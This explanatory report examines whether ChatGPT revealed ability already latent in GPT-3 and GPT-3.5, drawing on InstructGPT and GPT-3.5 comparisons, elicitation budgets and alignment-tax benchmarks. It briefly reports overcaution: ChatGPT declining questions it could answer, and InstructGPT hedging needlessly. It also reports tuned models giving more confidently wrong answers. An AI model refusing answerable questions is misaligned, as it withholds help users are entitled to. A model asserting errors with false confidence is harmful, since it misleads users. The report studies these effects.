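# ChatGPT and the capability overhang: how much ability was already in the model

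## What ChatGPT was built on, and what is meant by latent capability

ChatGPT is a conversational AI system that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It replies to messages written in ordinary language, taking account of the earlier conversation. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of examples how to produce text. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in 2022, and software developers could already pay to use closely related models. Much of the public nonetheless took ChatGPT for a leap in what AI could do, and people have argued ever since about whether that was right. The overhang reading is that ChatGPT revealed ability the underlying model already had. The product reading is that its effect came from its interface, price and availability to anyone, and didn't require any change in ability.

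### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers train a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, has a single objective, which *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) defines as predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The usual measure of success is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Pretraining lowers perplexity over an enormous quantity of text, and the model picks up grammar, facts and the conventions of computer code in the process because they help it predict the next token.

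Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text. Given the line "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", since lines like the first often appear in quizzes. That prediction is reasonable but useless to a person who wants an answer, and perplexity does not measure this kind of usefulness. In its documentation for *davinci-002*, a later base model, OpenAI tells developers that its base models are not trained to follow instructions.

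The same base model will probably produce "Paris" if the user writes a prompt that makes an answer the most likely continuation, for example by listing three questions with their answers and then a fourth question with no answer. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call a task zero-shot when the prompt contains no worked examples.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to continue an instruction by carrying it out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several outputs and say which they prefer, a second network called a reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions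 with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used both methods to turn its earlier model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The two models have the same architecture and differ only in the extra training on human data, so comparing them is a good way to test what post-training does.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way as InstructGPT. According to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022), trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the company mixed these with the InstructGPT data. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model. It trained ChatGPT against this model using the proximal policy optimisation algorithm and repeated the process several times.

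The launch post compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded when asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 and then played along with the premise. OpenAI picked the example, so it is weak evidence of how the models differed on average. But the date of Columbus's death is all over the web, and it would be surprising if InstructGPT's training data didn't include it. More likely, the model had learned the date, but its training had not led it to use that knowledge in its answer.

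Post-training can also hide ability. OpenAI listed as a limitation of ChatGPT that training the model to be cautious makes it decline some questions it can answer correctly.

### Thirty months from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It was more than ten times the size of any neural network trained before it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern stressed that the increase in size had not brought the diminishing returns many people expected. OpenAI sold access through an API, which let developers' programs send text to the model and receive text back.

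Codex followed in July 2021. OpenAI made it by training a GPT model further on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. OpenAI tested it on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, some comparable to simple job-interview questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reported that a version tuned further on self-contained functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, used descendants of these models, so by 2021 some programmers were already using a language model in their daily work. InstructGPT came in early 2022.

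AIwire (2022) reported in the week after ChatGPT's launch that GPT-3.5 was OpenAI's name for a series of models trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, and that the company had not announced the update earlier. Developers had already been using one of these models, text-davinci-002, for months, and many thought it was still GPT-3. On Monday 28 November OpenAI added text-davinci-003, which handled more complex instructions and wrote better long texts than its predecessors, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022). ChatGPT went online that Wednesday.

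Much of the later disagreement comes from comparing ChatGPT with different earlier models. ChatGPT was released two days after text-davinci-003 but thirty months after the GPT-3 of 2020, and the work done in those thirty months included pretraining on new data.

### Why "the model can do it" needs a budget

An ability was already in a model if the model would have shown it under conditions other than the usual ones. Elicitation is any means of getting an existing model to show what it can do: prompts, worked examples, tools, repeated sampling or light further training. Latent capability is performance that a model can reach with a small amount of elicitation but does not show in ordinary use. ChatGPT had some at launch. OpenAI noted in the launch post that the system might respond that it did not know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded.

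That definition depends heavily on what counts as "cheap". Suppose a tester gives a model 100 algebra problems with a plain prompt and gets 10 right answers. A colleague adds two worked examples and a request to set out the steps, and gets 40. Someone else trains the model lightly on 300 solved problems, none of them from the test, and gets 60. All three can truthfully report their score as what the model can do, though the highest is six times the lowest. Each score depends on an elicitation budget, meaning the effort, data and computation the tester was willing to use, so "the model can do algebra" has no definite meaning unless we know the budget.

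Tuning can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model scores 30 when asked plainly, 35 with the better prompt and 40 after the same tuning. It is well ahead of the first model on the plain test but well behind it after tuning. The second model is the better choice for a buyer who wants something to use this afternoon, but a regulator worried about what a determined group could get out of a model should look harder at the first.

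The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and its score with the best feasible elicitation. For the tester who published 10%, the gap is at least 50 points, and it may be larger because nobody has shown that 60% is the highest achievable score.

The jump from 40 to 60 is weaker evidence of latent capability than the jump from 10 to 40. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine its output, so unless the prompt gives away the answer, the model was already capable of whatever it produces. Tuning does change the weights, and the model might have learned some algebra from the 300 solved problems. One check is to tune a much weaker base model on the same problems. If its score also rises to 60, most of the ability came from the examples. If it stays near 10, the first model's score came mainly from its pretraining. Tuning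 with a million solved problems and a year of computing would be ordinary training, and a score of 95 afterward would be very little evidence of what the model could do at the start.

Repeated sampling can also mislead. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing gets the right answer at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time, so a tester who counts any success in ten as an ability will often credit a model with one it doesn't have.

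### Where the word "overhang" comes from

The term first referred to hardware. In *Hard takeoff*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that machine intelligence might arrive abruptly, partly because of what he called a hardware overhang. Processors of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, but nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking. Whoever worked it out would have all of it available at once. Yudkowsky also mentioned a subtler overhang in experimental data that people had gathered but were using inefficiently, so even then the idea extended beyond hardware.

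In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg described an argument that came out of a talk with Carl Shulman. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will run on roughly the biggest machine any project can afford, with little computing power left over for copies, and later progress will go at the pace of new hardware. If ideas are what hold it back, computers will keep getting cheaper during the wait, so a later arrival will be more abrupt because there will be enough hardware to run many copies immediately. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term, in what became the standard sense, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. Usage has since drifted. In a forum discussion titled *Taboo "compute overhang"*, one participant listed several different things he had been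 using that related phrase to mean, including breakthroughs by small groups far from the leading laboratories.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, moved the idea from computers to trained models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which he had written with colleagues there earlier in 2022, contrasts the smooth overall improvement of large models with the unpredictable arrival of particular skills. On 28 November, two days before ChatGPT came out, Clark (2022) discussed a list of 137 "emergent" abilities in issue 310 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. The researcher Jason Wei had compiled the list from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. An ability counts as emergent if small models fail at it and larger ones, past some size, abruptly do much better. Clark pointed out that people knew of these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each.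 He reasoned that there must be others nobody had thought to test, and so "today's models are far more capable than we think". He called this a capability overhang.

In Yudkowsky's version, computing power accumulates without the software to use it, while in Clark's, ability accumulates inside trained models and people lack the means to find it. The argument has a weakness, because Wei's list shows that larger models can do things smaller ones cannot, but not that any given model can do more than its users have found. For that, Clark relied on the patchiness of testing, which is a good reason to expect surprises but doesn't show how large they will be.

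A few days after the launch, the technology site The Verge used Clark's phrase to explain ChatGPT to general readers, but with a different meaning. Clark had meant abilities that nobody knew about. The Verge argued that access had been the bottleneck, since OpenAI had been selling GPT-3 to developers for some time and a free website now let everybody else use the technology. This second sense includes skills that developers knew well but the public had never seen. The two senses overlap, because millions of people trying things will find uses that a few hundred researchers never would. The second sense has kept broadening, and since 2025 some writers have used "capability overhang" for ability that people have access to but don't use. In this report, the term means a stock of latent capability that someone could release quickly.

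Latent capability can also shrink. In a later discussion, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one commenter's best guess was that the "elicitation overhang" had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4's release in 2023, because developers now use reinforcement learning to bring out most of the capability that is easy to reach.

### Three explanations of ChatGPT

People who say that ChatGPT "unlocked" something may have any of three explanations in mind, and each predicts different results.

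Pretraining may have added new ability between 2020 and 2022. The GPT-3.5 models had learned from newer text than GPT-3 and from a great deal of code. To test whether an ability was new, one has to compare the base models and put the same effort into eliciting it from each. If the 2020 model still fails at a task after careful prompting, many attempts and some light tuning, and the 2022 model succeeds, then the ability was new. Codex's code training is hard to classify. OpenAI did it after ordinary pretraining, which makes it post-training by definition. But predicting the next token of raw code is the same kind of learning as pretraining and could just as well add knowledge.

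Another explanation is that post-training brought out ability that was already there. This can be tested by comparing the same base model before and after post-training. Higher scores alone don't settle the question, because scores rise whether training teaches new abilities or elicits existing ones. The evidence favours eliciting if the untuned model matches or nearly matches the tuned one when prompted well, and if a small amount of training data is enough. If instead the tuned model reliably solves problems that the base model never solves in a thousand attempts, the training probably added new ability.

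The product explanation is that the ability was already present and in use, and that OpenAI put it in front of the public. An early NZ Herald report said that the technology was not strictly new, but that this was the first time the general public could use such a powerful tool through a free, simple web page. The same report also made a claim about ability, calling ChatGPT smarter and more flexible than earlier tools. A rush of new users cannot show whether access or ability made the difference, since a better model would also have attracted them. Better evidence for the product explanation would be a change in price or access that affected usage while the model stayed the same, or a blind comparison in which users saw little difference between ChatGPT and a well-prompted text-davinci-002.

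More than one of these explanations can be true, and whether the overhang explanation holds depends on which model is meant. GPT-3.5 could have gained an ability during pretraining that GPT-3 lacked in 2020, and that ability could then have gone largely unnoticed from early 2022 until November. It would have been latent in GPT-3.5 even though it was new since GPT-3.

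## InstructGPT: the same base model before and after training on human feedback

In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model on its API. Customers had been able to try early versions for more than a year. OpenAI had built InstructGPT from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the network's weights) and compared the tuned models with the untuned ones.

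### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, presumably because it usually didn't follow them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, and had them write the first instructions. It trained an early model on these instructions, offered the model on a web page called the Playground, and collected what customers typed there.

In the first stage of training, labelers wrote a good response to each of 12,725 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those responses. Labelers also wrote about nine in ten of the prompts.

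For the second stage, labelers ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. Each ranking contains several pairs, up to 36 for nine responses, so the 33,207 training prompts gave roughly ten times as many comparisons. OpenAI used them to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which turns a prompt and a response into a single score. For each pair, training minimises −ln σ(a − b), where a is the score of the preferred response, b is that of the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A gap of 1 between two scores means a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. When OpenAI left a group of labelers out of the training data, the reward models still predicted that group's choices 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there wasn't much room for better predictions.

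The third stage, reinforcement learning, needed no new human labels. The model wrote 256,000 responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Too much of this training can produce text that scores well but that people don't like. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty of 0.02 × ln(p/q) from each score, where p is the probability the current model gave the response and q is the probability the model trained on demonstrations gave it.

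### How much a good prompt recovered

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline, though, because giving a base model a bare instruction is close to the worst way to use it. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the original GPT-3 on standard language tasks, using 100 examples from each dataset. When they removed the word "Answer" from the end of the prompt, the model produced far fewer replies that they could read as answers on most datasets. Some of InstructGPT's 85% probably came from comparisons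 with text that made no attempt at the task.

GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt is a better comparison than GPT-3 alone. Two of the researchers competed to find the best text to put in front of a request, each spending an hour with GPT-3, and OpenAI used the text that earned the highest reward-model score. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the prompted model 71% of the time, give or take 4 points.

Since 50% would be a tie, the prompt closed 14 of the 35 points between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. But percentages bunch together near 100, so the reward model's scale is a better measure. On that scale, an 85% preference is a gap of 1.73 and a 71% preference is a gap of 0.90, so two hours of prompt-writing recovered about half of what the tuning gained. With the error margins, the share could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds, and the calculation assumes that labelers' preferences are consistent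 enough to add and subtract.

GPT-3 already had whatever ability the prompt recovered, since its weights hadn't changed. It is harder to tell whether it already had the rest, because more than two hours of work might have produced a better prompt, or the tuning might have taught the model something. *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), written for Scale AI, which had supplied some of the labelers, reports on a talk by Long Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's first author. Ouyang said it took "a surprising amount of work" to make the original models robust enough for commercial use, and that sometimes it couldn't be done. This was a judgement from experience rather than a measurement, but it suggests that prompts alone would not have closed the gap at any price a customer would pay.

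OpenAI also ran the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which already included any prompting techniques those customers had learned. The results barely changed. They also changed little when the outputs were judged by labelers who had produced none of the training data.

The content of the tuning data mattered more than the amount. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with the competition prompt, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to them 78% and 79% of the time. Public collections tend to contain tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification, while 57% of customers' prompts were requests for brainstorming or a piece of writing. About 13,000 demonstrations of roughly what customers wanted improved GPT-3 more than a million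 examples from either collection did. Other researchers later succeeded with about 1,000 demonstrations.

### Under 2% of the compute

Researchers often measure training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 calculations a second. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Training on demonstrations took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning run took 60, which together is 1.8% of the pretraining compute. But OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that this further training also used about 20,000 hours of human feedback, equal to ten people working full time for a year.

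OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes training on human feedback as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach with prompts. OpenAI's reason is that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so it had a limited ability to teach the model anything new.

That argument is sensible for broad skills, such as reading French or understanding a computer program. It is less convincing for narrow ones, since a short training run can still teach a habit or a format. The argument is also specific to its time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in small models. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as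 total compute grew. A developer who uses a third of the compute for reinforcement learning can't argue that the ability must have been there beforehand because the later training was small.

Better evidence comes from tasks that were rare in the tuning data. More than 96% of that data was in English, and very little of it was code, but InstructGPT could often answer questions about programs and follow instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. Those skills must have come almost entirely from pretraining. In one example, OpenAI asked what a list in a short program was for. GPT-3 answered with a meaningless set of multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a mostly correct explanation. But OpenAI noted that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time, so here the tuning made an existing skill more reliable. The evidence is anecdotal, because OpenAI chose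 the prompts to illustrate the point and didn't count successes on such tasks.

### The alignment tax

Training a model on what customers want can make it worse at other things, a loss that OpenAI calls an alignment tax. The scores below are from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and are for few-shot prompts. SQuADv2 tests answering questions about a passage, DROP tests answering questions that need counting or arithmetic on a passage, and HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The "Tuned 175B, no remedy" column gives scores for a model trained with reinforcement learning but without the remedy described below.

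| Test | GPT-3 175B | Tuned 175B, no remedy | InstructGPT 175B | GPT-3 1.3B | InstructGPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.4 | 23.9 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 31.4 | 27.7 |

OpenAI remedied this by mixing some pretraining into reinforcement learning. For every response the model wrote, OpenAI also trained it to predict the next token in eight examples from GPT-3's original data. This doubled the training time and prevented most of the drop in scores, with little effect on labelers' preferences. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did not restore the scores, even at 100 times its normal strength.

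Some of the alignment tax remained, especially without worked examples. On DROP, the zero-shot score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.2 for InstructGPT, possibly because the test scores a reply by its overlap with a short reference answer, which lowers the score of a model that has learned to reply in full sentences. If so, part of the tax is a change in how the model phrases its answers, not a loss of ability.

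Later studies found that the alignment tax depends on the task and on how far training raises the reward. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax grew as the reward rose, and that the best remedy was to average the model's weights from before and after the training. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tuned a model on preferences by another method and found no detectable loss on an extraction task, a loss of 3.5 points on producing structured data, and one of 30 points on a routing task. An average over many benchmarks can hide a large drop on a single task. In August 2022 OpenAI acknowledged that some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the base models, which the public benchmarks had not revealed.

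A loss of variety can also become a loss of ability when a user can make many attempts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on tasks that require a series of tool calls. The base models were given a light scaffold, and the post-trained models' extended reasoning was switched off. On a simulated shopping test, the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 31B solved 26% of tasks in all 128 attempts, while the base model solved none that reliably. But the post-trained version never solved 44% of the tasks, compared with 12% for the base model. Post-training had made some occasional successes dependable and eliminated others. InstructGPT's creators did not run this kind of test, so they could not have seen whether it had lost anything in the same way.

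### Preferred answers and harder problems

Tuning led labelers to prefer the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a much larger GPT-3 model, even though the larger model scored 23 points higher on HellaSwag and 11 points higher on both SQuADv2 and DROP. On all four tests in the table, the small model scored about the same as before tuning or somewhat worse, so its scores stayed close to what its size would predict.

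Another group found the same pattern on a task with a checkable result. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence, following written feedback. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%. At about 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-3 managed 1.1% and InstructGPT 2.5%. (The InstructGPT models on OpenAI's API had slightly different training from those in the paper.)

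A year later, OpenAI repeated the before-and-after test on a much stronger base model. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it. Some individual scores changed more, rising from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and falling from 91.4% to 86.2% on SAT maths. Multiple choice suits a base model because the question already fixes the form of the answer. OpenAI thought it was difficult to compare the models fairly on questions that call for a written answer, because its method of collecting answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

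The preference results still reflect real improvements. When a task supplied all the information needed, as in summarising an article, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also kept more often to explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs. These changes made it a better model for customers, but the gain was in doing what they asked. Most of the requests were for writing that GPT-3 could already produce in some form, so few of them would have shown whether InstructGPT could solve a problem that GPT-3 couldn't.

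Training on human preferences can also reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI had told labelers to value humility about uncertain claims, and it suspected this was why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. A more serious problem is that labelers can only penalise errors they notice. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested five families of models on 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers given with high confidence. The base models gave 38 to 104 such answers, and their post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many.

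InstructGPT therefore supports the overhang reading for writing, summarising and explaining. GPT-3 could do these things much better than it did when asked plainly, and a small amount of training made it do so by default. The study was not designed to test whether tuning also extended the range of problems the model could solve, since OpenAI did not give the untuned model many attempts at hard problems with known answers. The judges were also a small group working to OpenAI's instructions, and most comparisons had only one judge each.

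The result also may not hold for ChatGPT, because the GPT-3.5 models differed from GPT-3 in both pretraining and human feedback.

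## The GPT-3.5 models: which training stage added which ability

Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a new base model and then tuned it several times. It sold access to most of these models, so outside researchers could give them the same tests and see at which stages the scores rose. The results depend heavily on whether the prompt contained worked examples.

### The family

The main source on the family is OpenAI's model index for researchers, a web page the company published in late 2022 and has since taken down. Ye and colleagues used it to draw a family tree of the models before testing six of them.

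| Model | Available from | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | 2020 | None | Pretraining, mostly on web text and books |
| text-davinci-001 | Early 2022 | davinci | Supervised tuning |
| code-davinci-002 | Spring 2022 | Not published | Pretraining on text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | Spring 2022 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised tuning |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF |
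| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | A GPT-3.5 model | Example conversations, then RLHF |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | text-davinci-003 | Tuning for chat |

The spring dates are approximate. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), in *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, put the start of code-davinci-002's public test between April and July, and the release of text-davinci-002 in May or June. Both models may have come out earlier. Weights & Biases' *New Versions of GPT-3 and Codex via the OpenAI API* reprints an OpenAI notice, posted on 8 April, about new versions of GPT-3 and Codex, but the notice doesn't name the models.

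The lineage of the latest models is also uncertain. Fu, Peng and Khot treat text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT as separate descendants of code-davinci-002, while Ye and colleagues treat gpt-3.5-turbo as a descendant of text-davinci-003. ChatGPT wasn't available through the API at launch, so researchers who wanted to test it systematically generally used gpt-3.5-turbo, which came out three months later at a tenth of text-davinci-003's price. Ye and colleagues suspect that gpt-3.5-turbo is a smaller network. If so, some of its lower scores come from its size rather than from tuning for chat.

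The index also showed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which uses no reward model or reinforcement learning. The company tuned the model on responses that people had written and on model outputs that labelers had given the top score of 7 out of 7. For most of 2022, many researchers had thought text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF, because OpenAI called it an InstructGPT model and the InstructGPT paper was about RLHF. Some blamed RLHF for the model's odd habits. The first model in the GPT-3.5 line trained with reinforcement learning was text-davinci-003.

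Comparing code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 measures the effect of supervised tuning, and comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closer than any other comparison to measuring the effect of reinforcement learning. Neither comparison fully isolates the training method, because OpenAI used the best data it had at the time for each model, so the data changed too. The top-rated outputs used to train text-davinci-002 also probably came mostly from models that OpenAI had already tuned, so it could have picked up the habits of an RLHF model by imitating one.

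### The argument that tuning only unlocked ability

Fu, Peng and Khot published an account of which training stage added each of GPT-3.5's abilities on 11 December 2022, eleven days after ChatGPT appeared. They hoped it would help others reproduce GPT-3.5. In their account, pretraining on 300 billion tokens gave GPT-3 its fluency, its knowledge of the world and its in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning made the models respond to requests, including kinds not in the tuning data. They suspected that training on code had added step-by-step reasoning. RLHF then brought longer answers, more balanced treatment of political subjects and refusals of improper questions.

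Their central claim is that by the time OpenAI had code-davinci-002, "all the abilities are there", and that later tuning unlocked them without adding any. They base this on how little data and compute such tuning used. OpenAI had reported about 77,000 instruction examples, a tiny amount compared with the pretraining text, and Google used 0.4% of PaLM's pretraining compute to tune it on instructions. OpenAI had made the same argument about InstructGPT, and it has the same weakness here.

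They also claimed that tuning weakens some abilities as it improves others. In their view, text-davinci-002 got better at tasks with no examples but worse at learning from examples in the prompt, known as in-context learning. They thought text-davinci-003 then recovered some of this ability, presumably because OpenAI had mixed ordinary text prediction into its training, while ChatGPT lost nearly all of it as it got better at keeping track of a conversation.

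The authors called the unlocking claim a strong hypothesis that was hard not to believe. They based their account of text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT on researchers' shared impressions, because almost nobody had yet run proper tests.

They were most surprised that RLHF led ChatGPT to decline questions outside its knowledge, such as questions about events after mid-2021. They concluded that the model already had some sense of what it didn't know and that RLHF had brought it out. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 supports the first part of this conclusion. The GPT-4 base model was well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer an 80% chance of being right, it was right about 80% of the time. So the information was already in the base model, but post-training, which tuned the model for human approval, made its calibration worse even as it taught the model to decline.

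Fu, Peng and Khot call code-davinci-002 the base model of the GPT-3.5 family, but they also think OpenAI had probably tuned it on instructions. If so, a comparison that starts from code-davinci-002 attributes some of the effects of post-training to pretraining. OpenAI's index lists it simply as the base for the later models.

### One gain, divided two ways

Ye and colleagues did much of the missing testing in 2023. They ran six models (all those in the table except ChatGPT) on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task, with and without worked examples. OpenAI limited how often they could call the models, so they used only 100 questions per dataset for davinci and code-davinci-002, and about 1,000 for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. They used the full datasets for the other two.

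One of the datasets, QQP, consists of pairs of questions from Quora. The model has to judge whether the two questions mean the same thing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the change from the model in the row above. Scores are averages over three prompts, except davinci's, which come from one.

| Model | Three examples | Change | No examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 70.0 | | 32.0 | |
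| code-davinci-002 | 79.0 | +9.0 | 37.7 | +5.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | 80.3 | +1.3 | 63.0 | +25.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 83.0 | +2.7 | 81.0 | +18.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 80.7 | −2.3 | 79.2 | −1.8 |

With three examples in the prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo beats davinci by 10.7 points. The new base model added 9.0 points, or 84% of that difference. Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning together added 4.0, and tuning for chat removed 2.3.

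Without examples in the prompt, the gap is 47.2 points. The new base model accounts for 12% of it, supervised tuning for 54% and reinforcement learning for 38%, with a small loss at the end. Testing only with examples would suggest that pretraining accounted for nearly all of the gap, while testing only without them would suggest that human feedback did.

The two base models' zero-shot scores, 32 and 38, are worse than a coin toss. About 63% of the pairs in QQP have different meanings, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 37. The base models scored close to that, which suggests that they answered "yes" to almost every pair. Three examples were enough to correct this. Most of the zero-shot gain from tuning therefore seems to come from correcting a bad default, as the unlocking claim predicts.

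Even the split of the zero-shot gain between the stages depends on which stage is counted first. OpenAI used the same supervised method on the old base model to produce text-davinci-001, which scored 36.4 without examples. Tuning the old base therefore added about 4 points and replacing the base without tuning added about 6, but doing both added 31. About 21 of those points appeared only when the better base model had also learned to respond to instructions. With three examples, the new base contributed more whichever stage is counted first. It added 9 points without tuning and 15 with it, while tuning changed the score by −5 points on the old base and +1 on the new one.

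These figures are rough. On 100 questions, a score of 70 or 79 has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the QQP scores alone don't prove that code-davinci-002 was better than davinci when both had examples. The wording of the prompt also matters. In the zero-shot scores that Ye and colleagues did not average over prompts, supervised tuning accounts for 74% of the gain instead of 54%.

### What three examples were worth

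The base models differ much more on other datasets in the same study. Each cell in the next table gives the score with three examples, followed by the score with none in brackets. In SQuAD 1.1, the model answers questions about a passage. In the tagging test, it labels the part of speech of each word in sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

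| Test | davinci | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 87 (69) | 87 (83) | 83 (78) | 90 (67) | 80 (55) |
| Tagging | 47 (0) | 86 (47) | 79 (71) | 84 (75) | 77 (no usable output) |
| MNLI | 34 (30) | 75 (48) | 70 (53) | 72 (64) | 69 (69) |

Given three examples, the 2020 GPT-3 did as well on SQuAD as the new base model and better than gpt-3.5-turbo, so in 2020 the model could already find an answer in a passage.

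On MNLI, by contrast, davinci scored 34% even with three examples, about what guessing among the three options would give. Code-davinci-002 scored 75%, and a 41-point gap is far too large to be explained by which 100 questions the researchers drew. Three examples are few, and more effort might have got more out of davinci. But the supervised tuning that produced text-davinci-001 raised the three-example score only to 49%, whereas text-davinci-002, tuned by the same method on the new base model, reached 70%. OpenAI may have improved the tuning data in between, but the most likely explanation is that most of this ability was new in the GPT-3.5 base model.

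The same numbers are a test of the claim that tuning trades one skill for another. Adding examples to the prompt raised code-davinci-002's MNLI score by 27 points, text-davinci-002's by 18 and text-davinci-003's by 8, but did not raise gpt-3.5-turbo's. On QQP the benefit shrank from 41 points to 17, then to about 2 for each of the last two models. Tuning had in effect replaced the examples, so users no longer had to write them.

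It is less clear whether the models also got worse at using examples. On all three tests in the table, the three-example score drops at text-davinci-002, recovers at text-davinci-003 and drops again at gpt-3.5-turbo. Fu, Peng and Khot had described the same sequence from impressions alone. But the first drop is only 4 to 6 points, within the margin of error on any one test, and scores rose on some other datasets. On CoNLL 2003, a test of finding names in news reports, supervised tuning raised the three-example score from 55 to 62. Gpt-3.5-turbo produced no usable tagging output without examples but scored 77 with three, so the claim that the chat model gave up nearly all its in-context learning was wrong, at least for gpt-3.5-turbo.

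"Trade" is also misleading because zero-shot scores did not always rise. On SQuAD they fell from 83 for code-davinci-002 to 55 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Ye and colleagues note that the chat model tends to answer in full sentences, which score badly even when they contain the right answer. The same may have happened to InstructGPT on DROP. When three examples showed the expected form of answer, the chat model's SQuAD score rose to 80, so much of the apparent loss came from how the answers were scored.

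Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes responses more human-like without directly improving performance, and that text-davinci-003 performed about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks. In their tests, the two models scored about the same on QQP and MNLI when the prompt included examples. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored 18 points higher on QQP and 12 points higher on MNLI. Those are large improvements for anyone who just types a question, whether or not they reflect greater underlying ability.

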